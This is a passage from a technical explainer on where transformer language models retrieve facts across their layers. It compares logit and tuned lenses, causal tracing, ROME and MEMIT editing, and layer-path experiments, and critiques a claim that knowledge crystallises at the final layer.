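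Like any trained probe, the tuned lens may do part of the lookup itself, and so may show an answer at an earlier layer than the one where the model retrieves it. The logit lens tends to show the answer too late. Running both gives some idea of how much the estimated layer depends on the lens.

### Running a lens on a fact

The experimenter runs the prompt once, saves the state at the final position after every layer, and applies both lenses to each saved state. At the position of "Merkel", the model is predicting the next word, "is", so a lens applied there reveals little about the answer, "German". Tokenizers usually treat "German" with a space in front as a different token from "German" without one, so the experimenter should track whichever the model would output. The experimenter can also check that the logit lens reading after the last layer matches the model's actual output. For each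 layer, the experimenter then records the answer's rank in the vocabulary, its probability and its selection margin.

Rank is a popular choice, and it behaves oddly. Suppose that the logits of 50,000 competing tokens follow a bell curve, and that the logit of "German" climbs evenly away from their average:

| Logit of "German", in standard deviations above the average | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
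| Approximate rank | 25,000 | 7,900 | 1,100 | 69 | 3 | 1 |

The token enters the top ten at about 3.6 standard deviations. If its logit climbs from 0 to 5 standard deviations in equal steps over 28 layers, it gets there at about layer 20. Tracking only the top ten would therefore miss the rise through about the first two thirds of the network. Real logits don't follow an exact bell curve, but a late entry into the top ten is still compatible with a steady climb. Distinguishing gradual from sudden recall requires measuring the margin or the logit itself.

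### Predictions that settle before the last layer

Early work with the logit lens showed that the top token often settles before the last layer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) called this saturation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. It occurs when an update moves the model's eventual output token into first place and it stays there. In 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text, they found 1,184 cases in which an MLP caused saturation before the last layer of a 16-layer model, and 1,579 in a 24-layer GPT-2.

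They also split each MLP update into the contributions of single neurons. At saturation in GPT-2, the ten largest contributions gave the winning token a mean score of 1.3 and a maximum of 8.5, while the maximum for ten random contributions was 0.2. This suggests that a handful of neurons made the step, but larger contributions than usual are expected in these layers because they were chosen as the ones where the token took the lead.

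*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) reports that in the layers after saturation, the second-ranked token settles, then the third, and so on. It treats settling each token as a separate task and shows that an intervention can make the model switch from the first task to the second. For the Merkel prompt, the network might settle on "German" and then use several layers to determine whether "English" or "Russian" ranks second.

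The layer at which a prediction settles also varies with the difficulty of the question. Belrose and colleagues compared that layer with the point in training at which Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same question. On all eleven tasks they report, questions that took longer to learn also tended to take more layers to answer, although the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. A single saturation layer for a whole model is therefore an average over easy and hard prompts. Saturation also tracks only the top token, so it is not enough to show that recall happens at a single point.

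### Early guesses and longer answers

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to examine the layers before saturation in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, although those ten make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. They conclude that the model first predicts from word frequency and then refines the prediction as it processes the context.

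The logit lens shows nearly the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. They also tested whether the tuned lens favours common words because of its training, by reducing the weight of "the" in that training by a factor of 1,000. "The" still appeared very often in the early layers, which makes a simple training artefact less likely. Calling these early predictions guesses may still be too strong. A lens trained to match the final output has to fall back on average token frequencies when it can decode nothing specific from a state, so a top-ranked "the" at layer 1 may only mean that there was nothing more to decode.

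For facts, Gupta and colleagues used MQuAKE, a dataset of about 9,200 facts, and kept the prompts that each model answered correctly. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, one-token answers became the top prediction at layer 15 on average. The first token of a longer answer became the top prediction at about layer 25, both in Pythia 6.9B and in Llama 3 8B. Later tokens did so much earlier. In Pythia 6.9B's three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

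The later tokens are easier because the first one narrows the choice. Once "New" follows "The Statue of Liberty is located in", almost nothing can come next except "York". The layer at which the first token appears is therefore the best measure of recall, and averaging over all the tokens of an answer would make recall look earlier than it was. The gap between short and long answers is harder to interpret because the two groups contain different facts (in Llama 3 8B, 1,868 with one-token answers and 353 with three-token ones). Names that fit into a single token tend to be common, so longer answers may appear at deeper layers partly because they are rarer.

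Wrong answers develop across the layers in a fairly similar way. Gupta and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5, to pick out the cases in which a model had stated something false, rather than continued with a phrase like "the best city in the world". The later tokens of these false answers again tended to need fewer layers than the first, although longer answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers. So a curve that rises through the middle layers and settles near the top doesn't show that the model has recalled anything true.

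Gupta and colleagues also checked the lens against patching, in tasks where the model had to choose from fixed options. The lens results suggested that the valid options (A, B, C and D, for example) reach the top ranks in the first half of the network and that the model chooses between them later. The researchers then moved states from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the states came from early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from later layers. In three of the four models, this switch happened at about the depth the lens results had suggested. In Llama 3 8B, the lens estimate was too late, because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, was among the top tokens for many layers.

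### When memory and context disagree

Lens readings can also show at which layer one answer becomes more likely than another. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. The model must choose between "Warsaw", which it has memorised, and "London", which it has just read. They applied the logit lens after every layer and recorded the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, averaged over 500 prompts. In all the model families they tested (Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3), the log-probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

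This is a continuous measure, and few lens results cover so many models. But it shows when the model chooses between the answers, and "Warsaw" could have been available long before then. Averaging can also hide early differences. If half the prompts strongly favoured "Warsaw" at layer 10 and the other half "London", the mean difference would be about zero. The lack of a difference in early layers is also weak evidence because the plain logit lens, which was used here, is least reliable there. The outcome is also sensitive to wording. In Qwen3 14B, rephrasing the question raised the share of memorised answers from 0 to 95 per cent.

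### The claim that knowledge crystallises at the last layer

Unlike these results, *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) places recall at a single layer. Gao tested models from five families on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The share of correct answers that never entered the top ten predictions before the last layer ranged from 26.8 per cent in Mistral 7B to 93.4 per cent in Pythia 6.9B. Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the final layers rather than building up gradually.

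The measure behind this is the Factual Emergence Point, the first layer at which the answer $a$ ranks among the top ten in the logit lens:

$$L_{\text{FEP}} = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{rank}(a, z^{l}) \le 10\,\}$$

If the answer doesn't reach the top ten at any earlier layer, Gao assigns it the last layer. A score of 28 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B can therefore mean that the answer reached the top ten at layer 28 or that it never did. Gao's table labels this row "final / never" and puts 702 of the 817 questions in it, and the paper does not separate the two cases. An answer that never reaches the top ten can't show when recall happens, since the model may not have recalled it.

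Many of the 702 are probably nevers. On the three models for which Gao reports accuracy, the base versions picked the correct option from TruthfulQA's list only 19 to 22 per cent of the time. Picking from a list isn't the same as producing an answer, so we can't count the nevers from these figures, but these models clearly preferred a wrong answer on most questions. When Gao required the correct answer to rank first instead of in the top ten, all 817 questions scored 28, meaning that no correct answer ranked first at any earlier layer. That would be very strange if Qwen had been giving many of these answers, because the top token often settles early in other models. The simplest explanation is that the token Gao tracked was hardly ever the model's top token at any layer, including the last.

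The curve tracks only the first token of an answer that may be a whole sentence, so if the reference answer begins with "The", it shows the rank of "The". A model that knows the fact could instead begin with "No" or "It". Gao checked later tokens on 100 questions and found that their average emergence point differed by less than half a layer. But in Gupta and colleagues' correctly recalled facts, later tokens appeared 7 to 15 layers before the first. One would expect a difference as small as Gao's if most of the tokens never appeared and received the same assigned value.

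It is possible to work out roughly where the remaining answers emerged. If a share $s$ of the questions gets the last layer $L$, and the average over all questions is $m$, the others must average $(m - sL)/(1 - s)$. Applying this to Gao's figures gives the last column here:

| Model and lens | Layers | Final or never | Average, all questions | Average, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, logit lens | 32 | 93.4% | 30.8 | about 14 |
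| Gemma 7B, logit lens | 28 | 89.8% | 27.4 | about 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, logit lens | 28 | 85.9% | 27.3 | about 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned lens | 28 | 85.7% | 25.1 | about 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logit lens | 32 | 71.0% | 29.4 | about 23 |
| Mistral 7B, logit lens | 32 | 27.1% | 26.3 | about 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 37.3% | 25.5 | about 24 |

So the very late averages come mostly from the assigned values. The last column isn't a good estimate of when recall happens either, because the answers that appear may be unrepresentative. Some of them probably begin with common words, which the tuned lens tends to rank highly from the first layers on. Still, the column shows that when Gao's method observed an answer before the last layer, it usually did so several layers earlier.

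The bottom row comes from a pilot on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. Instruction tuning cut the final-or-never share from 85.9 to 37.3 per cent, while the other answers emerged at about the same depth as before. This is consistent with the share depending heavily on how often a model answers in the expected form.

### Which objections the replies meet

Gao anticipates some of these doubts, including the most obvious one, that the logit lens can't read the middle layers. Gao replies that the tuned lens classes almost the same share of questions as final-or-never, 85.7 per cent against 85.9 for the logit lens. But the lenses often disagree about individual questions. They gave the same emergence point for only 74.9 per cent of the questions, and that figure includes every question that is final-or-never under both. So at least 11 per cent must be final-or-never under the logit lens only,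 and nearly as many under the tuned lens only. A better lens also wouldn't distinguish answers that appear late from answers that never appear.

Gao also varied the threshold. Even when it was loosened to the top 100, 64.7 per cent of answers didn't reach it before the last layer. This addresses the objection that ten is an arbitrary number, but not the objection about absent answers. In the bell-curve example above, a token that climbed evenly to 2.5 standard deviations would finish in about 310th place, and Gao's method would record it as crystallising at the last layer.

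The third reply is a control task in which the model judges whether a text is positive or negative. In Qwen2.5 7B, only 0.5 per cent of the answers on this task were final-or-never, against 84.9 per cent of the factual answers in a sample of the same size. This shows that the method can find early answers when they exist. But the control answers are one-word labels on a task that the model can do, whereas the factual ones are the openings of sentence-long answers that it mostly gets wrong. Either difference could produce the gap, even if factual recall played no part in it.

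Gao excludes Pythia 6.9B and Gemma 7B from the control because they can't do the sentiment task, so their scores don't show when the answer emerges. Both models scored 100 per cent, which would otherwise suggest that sentiment also crystallises at the last layer. Gao is right to exclude them, but the same reasoning would exclude most of the TruthfulQA questions.

A fairly simple rerun would settle the matter, using only facts that the model answers correctly and whose answers are one token long. The tracked token would then always rank first at the last layer, so no answer could count as late merely because the model never gave it. The experimenter would apply both lenses and record the margin as well as the rank. If Gao is right, most correct answers should still stay outside the top ten until the last layer, and most of the rise in the margin should happen there.

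Gupta and colleagues' one-token facts already meet the first two conditions, and both they and Gao tested Pythia 6.9B. Gao found that 93.4 per cent of answers in this model were final-or-never, while Gupta and colleagues found that correct one-token answers reached first place at layer 15 of 32 on average. The question remains partly open because the two studies used different lenses on this model, and an average first crossing doesn't show how suddenly the margin rose. But the layer 15 average is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts generally stay hidden until the end.

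### Answers that a lens misses and answers that go unused

Even a perfect rerun would show only the layer at which "German" becomes readable as a word. At earlier layers, the state at "is" might contain "the language of Germany" in a form that a later MLP converts into the word, and the logit lens would miss it. The tuned lens can correct for a change of format only if a single matrix and a fixed shift can undo it. If the answer depends on a combination of two properties, neither of which favours "German" alone, both lenses could miss the answer until a later layer combined them. When a lens first reads the answer at a late layer, the model may therefore have computed it much earlier and only then converted it into a word.

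A lens may also make the opposite error and pick up an answer that the later layers never use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing directions from the states of Pythia 410M. After layer 18, the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to matter most to the model (a correlation of 0.89), and none was important to the lens alone. This result is reassuring about the lens in general, but it is an average over ordinary text and doesn't show that the model uses a particular answer in a particular prompt.

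A model doesn't always output the answer that can be read from its earlier layers. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models a series of wrongly answered examples before a question, accuracy read through the tuned lens peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The later layers overrode right answers that had been readable earlier. To find out which layers the output depends on, an experimenter has to change their states and see what happens to the answer.

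## Restoring and removing layers at the subject

Much of what people say about where language models store facts is based on causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter corrupts the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original computation one piece at a time to see which pieces bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied this method to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

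### Causal tracing

For the Merkel prompt, this takes three runs. The first is an ordinary run, in which the experimenter saves every state and notes the probability of "German". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Angela" and "Merkel" before the first layer. The prompt still calls for a language, but the name is now unreadable, so "German" becomes less likely. In the third run they add the same noise but put back one saved state, such as the one at "Merkel" after layer 15, and let the later layers carry on from there. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_r$ are the probabilities of "German" in the ordinary, noisy and repaired runs, then

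$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_r - P_*$$

Meng and colleagues ran this experiment on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, a drop of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject position, after layer 15 (counting from 0), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states near the top of the network at the final position also had large effects, as expected, because restoring the last state restores the output itself.

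The state after layer 15 includes the contributions of every layer up to that point. To find out which layers mattered, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of individual MLPs and attention layers, and found "generally negligible effects". They took this as a sign that the decisive information accumulates across layers. This result, reported in an appendix, favours the gradual account, although the paper is known for locating facts in the middle layers. From then on, they restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at a time. With ten MLPs restored at the subject position, the indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for ten attention layers at the same position.

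They also tested whether an early state could recover the correct answer without help from later MLPs. They restored the state at the subject position but held the later MLPs there to their outputs from the noisy run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention layers in the same way made no such difference. The early states evidently depended on the MLPs above them to add information that the higher states already contained.

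### What a ten-layer window does to the curve

Restoring ten layers at once makes any effect look spread out. Meng and colleagues plot the result for layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ at layer $l$, so if layer 17 alone did all the work, every window plotted from layer 12 to layer 21 would include it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring layer 17 is worth 6 points and nothing else is worth anything. Suppose instead that each of layers 13 to 22 is worth 0.6 points and that their effects simply add up. The windows would show this:

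| Plotted layer | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17 does everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten layers share the work | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

At half its height, the hump from a single layer is ten layers wide and the hump from ten layers is eleven. In a single prompt, the flat top would show that the hump came from one layer, but averaging across prompts removes the flat top. If every prompt relied on one layer, and each layer from 13 to 22 was used equally often, the average would match the bottom row exactly.

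Restoring a window of layers together can also exaggerate a weak effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares restoring several MLPs together with restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. The joint effect was typically at least 20 per cent larger at its peak across the window sizes, measures and kinds of corruption tested. The peak at layer 15 was fairly weak with single layers and became more pronounced as the window grew. The prominence of the peak in the middle layers is therefore partly due to the use of windows.

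Prompts also differ in which window of ten MLP outputs matters most. Restoring the best fixed window, centred on layer 17, raised the right answer's average probability to 15.0 per cent. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window for each prompt, the average was 23.6 per cent, not far below the undamaged model's 27 per cent. Part of the increase from 15.0 to 23.6 comes from selection, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, but facts with different peak layers would also produce an increase.

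### Editing one layer, or six

To test their account, Meng and colleagues changed facts in the weights of a single MLP, using the ROME method. They treat the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key, the pattern of neuron activity that a name produces, into a value, the vector that the layer outputs. To make the model believe that Merkel's mother tongue is French, the method first averages the key $k_*$ for her name over many random preceding texts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "French" when the layer outputs it at "Merkel". Finally, it changes $W$ so that the key produces the new value and other keys are disturbed as little as possible:

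$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. In tests of 7,500 invented facts on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the invented one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edits.

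This shows that one layer can hold a fact, but not that training put it there. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) also supports the first point, with a formula for building a fact-storing MLP that requires no training and works inside a transformer. The architecture therefore allows a lookup in one layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

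Their next method, MEMIT, dropped the single layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test with held MLPs on GPT-J and found that the MLPs mattered up to about layer 8. They chose layers 3 to 8 for editing. The method finds a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the state $h^{L}$ at the subject position after the top edited layer $L$. It then works upwards, and asks each layer $l$ to add

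$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 closes the remainder. If each layer makes its intended change, all six contribute equally. Each change alters the input to the layers above, so the method recomputes the states after each one.

MEMIT assumes that every MLP in the range adds to a memory at the subject position, which attention reads later. This is plausible because the residual stream is a running sum. But Meng and colleagues divided each edit equally among the layers because of earlier evidence that small changes to weights are safer. They didn't measure how the original fact was divided, and MEMIT's success doesn't settle that. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, against 21.0 per cent for ROME. However, MEMIT solves for all the facts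 together while ROME inserts them one by one, so the advantage doesn't come only from using more layers.

### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied the question by removing everything a lookup doesn't need. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia 2.8B assigned more than half its probability to the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football). In a name like "Michael Jordan", neither word alone identifies the sport. The network has to combine them, and the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball shouldn't lead it to predict basketball for a Michael Duncan.

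The Google DeepMind team found that attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. From layer 2 onwards, they could replace the attention outputs with their averages with little loss in performance. This left five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, with about 10,000 neurons each. They read out the sport with a classifier built from the weights of an attention head that the model uses for this purpose, so they did not need to train a probe. The classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time after layer 6, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8.

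The number five partly depends on where the researchers stopped adding layers. With attention removed and without the preceding example in the prompt, accuracy was 85 per cent when the stack ended at layer 6 and reached 94 per cent with more layers. The researchers note that they could have chosen almost any endpoint from layer 4 to layer 15, since the simplified circuit's match to the model improved fairly continuously as they added layers.

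Google DeepMind then ran three tests of whether the lookup happens in one step. If it does, each neuron would respond directly to a combination of names and add the associated facts to the state. The five MLPs would work in parallel, and a single layer could in principle replace them.

One test cut the connection between each pair of MLPs by replacing what the lower one passes to the upper one with its average, while leaving the route to the later attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when the connection started at MLP 2. The team points out that this could happen even if MLP 2 looked nothing up. If MLP 2 changed every name in the same way, such as by doubling the surname's vector, later MLPs might depend on that change, and cutting the connection would still hurt performance.

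Another test used nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could recall. If neurons detect the name and then supply everything about him, the neurons that matter for one fact should matter for the rest. The team removed neurons one at a time and compared the effect on recall of each fact. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between two facts that are both years, when he entered the NBA draft and when he appeared at an Olympics.

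The most elaborate test asked which neurons do the combining. For a neuron's activity $E$, with $A$ standing for the first name Michael and $B$ for the surname Jordan, the team computed

$$E(A,B) - E(\text{not }A,B) - E(A,\text{not }B) + E(\text{not }A,\text{not }B)$$

This quantity is zero if the neuron only adds up its responses to the two names, and positive if it responds specially to the pair. By comparing the quantity before and after each neuron's nonlinear function, the team could distinguish neurons that combine the names from neurons that pass on a combination made earlier. In the median case, neurons that feed the sport-reading head directly did only about 23 per cent of the combining. The rest must have come from earlier neurons, so the lookup has intermediate steps. The team has limited confidence in this result because it depends on differences of differences and on several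 subjective choices.

In the intermediate layers, the accuracy of a probe for the sport started at about 50 per cent (chance was 33) and rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step from layer 4 to layer 5. This did not fit the team's best guess, "hash and lookup", in which early MLPs scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one with a word in common, and later MLPs map the codes to sports. If that were right, the probe should do no better than chance until the lookup begins, and jump after that. One neuron in layer 5 accounted for part of the larger step. It was more active for baseball players than for others, and removing it raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its incoming weights suggest that it partly amplifies a sport that earlier layers have already identified.

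The MLPs also gave larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in the lowest layers, which a pure scrambling stage wouldn't do. But most MLPs did break up the simple sum of first name and surname, as scrambling requires. The team concluded that the one-step and strict two-stage versions are both false. A looser version, in which early layers mostly scramble but also identify some sports, fits the results but is very hard to refute. The team found no intermediate state that a person could describe.

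For this lookup, the evidence favours several layers working together over a single layer. The smooth probe curve is the weakest evidence, because it is an average over athletes and could hide sharp steps that occur at different layers for different athletes. The tests that cut connections and the combination test don't have that weakness, but they cover only one kind of fact, with three possible answers, in one model.

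### Qwen models and diffusion models

The components with the largest restoration effect differ between models. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models, using 100 correctly completed facts for each, and found that early attention layers were more important in Qwen-based models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLPs had the larger effect, and disabling those MLPs removed much of that effect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, restoring early attention had a large effect, concentrated in one layer, but disabling the same attention layers changed little.

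Choe and colleagues blame the disabling method, which substitutes noisy outputs and so may leave some of attention's influence in place. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, the results agreed with those from restoring layers. But attention could have this effect without storing any facts. The noise garbles "Angela" as well as "Merkel", so restoring the early attention that combines the two may only repair the name. Meng and colleagues saw stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, and suggested that models with fewer layers may have to combine the parts of a name within a layer or two. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers and follows the GPT pattern.

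*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* applies the test to a different class of model. LLaDA-8B learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, and every position can attend to words on both sides, so the subject position can see a relation that comes after it. The researchers masked the subject instead of adding noise, and measured the share of the lost probability that each repair recovered:

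| Part restored in LLaDA-8B | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Any single MLP | about 0.03 at most |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

No single MLP has much effect, but eight of them together recover most of the answer. When the researchers let the subject tokens in layer 0 attend only to the words of the relation, that attention layer kept 84 per cent of its effect. The lookup in this model therefore starts from a mixture of subject and relation. In GPT and Llama, the causal mask prevents subject tokens from attending to a relation that comes later, so these figures are not direct evidence about those models.

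In the same study, restoring ten layers at once produced a second peak at layers 18 to 25. The researchers call this peak an artefact of restoring layers together, because each of those layers had a tiny effect when restored alone. That reason isn't enough by itself, since the early MLPs have equally small individual effects. The researchers also offer an analysis in which the late layers pass on information the early layers have retrieved.

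### Many small shares, or spare copies

Eight MLPs that each add at most 0.03 account for at most 0.24, far less than 0.781, but this gap doesn't prove that the layers depend on one another. In the earlier example, the margin between "German" and "English" goes from −4 to +4. If eight layers each add one unit, restoring one of them in a damaged run moves the margin from −4 to −3 and raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.047, a gain of 0.03. Restoring all eight raises the probability to 0.982. Because the effect is measured in probability, layers that contribute equally and independently can each seem negligible even though restoring them together produces almost the full effect.

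Small effects from single layers also fit redundancy, in which the network has more capacity than it uses. Suppose that each of the eight layers could add two units but that the total never exceeds eight, so any four layers are enough. The table compares the margins with those for equal shares, and with a network in which any one layer can supply the whole answer:

| Arrangement | Restore one | Remove one | Remove four | Remove six | Remove eight |
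|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer adds an eighth | −3 | +3 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Any four are enough | −2 | +4 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Any one is enough | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | −4 |

In the first two rows, restoring one layer leaves "English" as the top answer, and removing one leaves "German" as the top answer. Removing four layers distinguishes the two rows. With equal shares, the margin falls in proportion to the number of layers removed, but with spare capacity, it stays the same until too few layers are left. A single retrieving layer would be easy to spot because it would be the only one that changed the answer when restored or removed.

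To run this test on a real model, the experimenter should vary both the size of the groups and which layers they contain, since spare copies may sit in layers that are far apart. Hochman and colleagues search for such alternatives systematically. Replacing the removed outputs with ones from prompts about other people is safer than replacing them with zeros, because zeros may produce states unlike any that the later layers normally receive. Removing equally large groups elsewhere in the network shows how much of the damage comes simply from removing that many layers. Here too, the experimenter should record the margin rather than a top-1 score.

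### Layers that compensate for a missing one

Removal also brings back the problem of backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another changed its output and made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

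This kind of self-repair biases removal experiments against the step account, because even a layer that retrieved the whole fact could look unnecessary. But some of the compensation may not come from a second copy of the fact. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs lower the score of whichever token is in the lead. If removing a layer weakens support for "German", these MLPs may lower its score less, so the margin partly recovers even though no other layer has retrieved anything.

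An experimenter can estimate how much the later layers repair the damage by removing the layer twice, once normally and once with the later layers held to their original outputs. The difference between the two losses is the effect of the later layers' response. This is an imperfect measure of repair, because holding the later layers fixed also hides the damage to those that depend on the removed layer's output. McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually affected only a few later ones, so it should often be possible to check these individually.

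### Edits that work where tracing finds little

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best layer for editing a fact is the one where causal tracing suggests it is stored. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, each at several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

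ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all facts were close to the maximum and tracing may have had little left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, a task that closely copies the tracing experiment.

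Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change has the most effect. They credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They explain the remaining mismatch between tracing and editing results by saying that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle MLPs, although edits also worked well outside the middle.

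The result is evidence against a single retrieval layer shared by all facts. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, some at layers 1 to 3 and some at layers 16 to 20. But the result doesn't rule out that each fact has its own layer. Suppose that GPT-J looks up Merkel's language entirely in layer 9. An edit at layer 6 or layer 15 could still write a vector for "French" strong enough to outweigh the "German" from layer 9. The same edits would work if layers 5 to 12 each supplied a part of "German", so a successful edit at one layer is not evidence for either account.

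## Finding where the subject's representation becomes sufficient

Restoring and removing MLPs shows which parts of the network influence an answer, but not how much processing a name needs before the model can answer a question about it. Hochman and colleagues measure this in Llama 3.1 8B and the 36-layer Qwen3 8B. For each model, they took 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues created for their editing experiments.

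### Freezing the name

They find the sufficiency layer by copying the name's states upwards, an operation that they call lock:

$$h_e^{l+k} \leftarrow h_e^{l} \qquad \text{for every } k > 0$$

Here $e$ stands for the tokens of the subject's name. The rest of the network runs as usual. Attention heads at "is" can still read from "Merkel" in the upper layers, but the frozen state is the same in each layer. In the paper's illustration, freezing Merkel's name too early makes the model output "The", and layer 9 is the first layer where freezing it gives the correct answer.

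The average sufficiency layer was 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, roughly a sixth and a quarter of the way through the layers. If anything, this method places sufficiency too late. The upper heads normally read states that many more layers have processed, so a lock can fail because those heads can't read an early state properly, even if it already contains the necessary information.

A lock also leaves the states below layer $l$ unchanged, so the position of "is" can get information about Merkel from those layers as well as from the frozen state. The name therefore needs no further processing after the sufficiency layer, but the state at that layer may not be enough to produce the answer alone.

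### Searching for the necessary layers

To find which layers the name has to pass through, Hochman and colleagues test a candidate list of layers, which they call a path, with an operation called isolate. It feeds the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly into the first layer on the list, then feeds that layer's output directly into the next one, and so on. At the layers in between, the subject positions hold the states from the Bill Gates run, so anything those layers pass on to "is" concerns Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

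Trying every list would take too long, so the search greedily takes the longest jump that works at each step. In the illustration, a jump from the embeddings to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. The longest jump that works from there is to layer 8. After each trial jump, the layers above run normally, and the answer must be right both with and without a lock at layer 9. The search ends when it reaches layer 9, or earlier if locking the output of the latest layer on the path already gives "German".

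The resulting path is minimal in the sense that dropping a layer from it should spoil the answer, but it may not be the shortest path. For example, if going through layer 3 would have allowed a jump straight to layer 9, the search would have missed that route by choosing layer 4 first.

### Llama uses nearly every layer

The paper's title calls retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6 per cent of the paths skip at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1 per cent do. The average path length is 5.91 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen (the match with Qwen's average sufficiency layer is a coincidence). These lengths count the embedding as a step, so the paths contain 4.91 and 6.97 layers. If the layer numbers start at 0, the layers available up to the sufficiency layer number 5.61 and 8.97 on average. The table also includes the alternative paths, which come from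 a second search that may go beyond the sufficiency layer:

| | Llama, primary | Qwen, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Layers available | 5.61 | 8.97 | 14.93 | 19.06 |
| Layers used | 4.91 | 6.97 | 8.47 | 9.47 |
| Share used | 88% | 78% | 57% | 50% |

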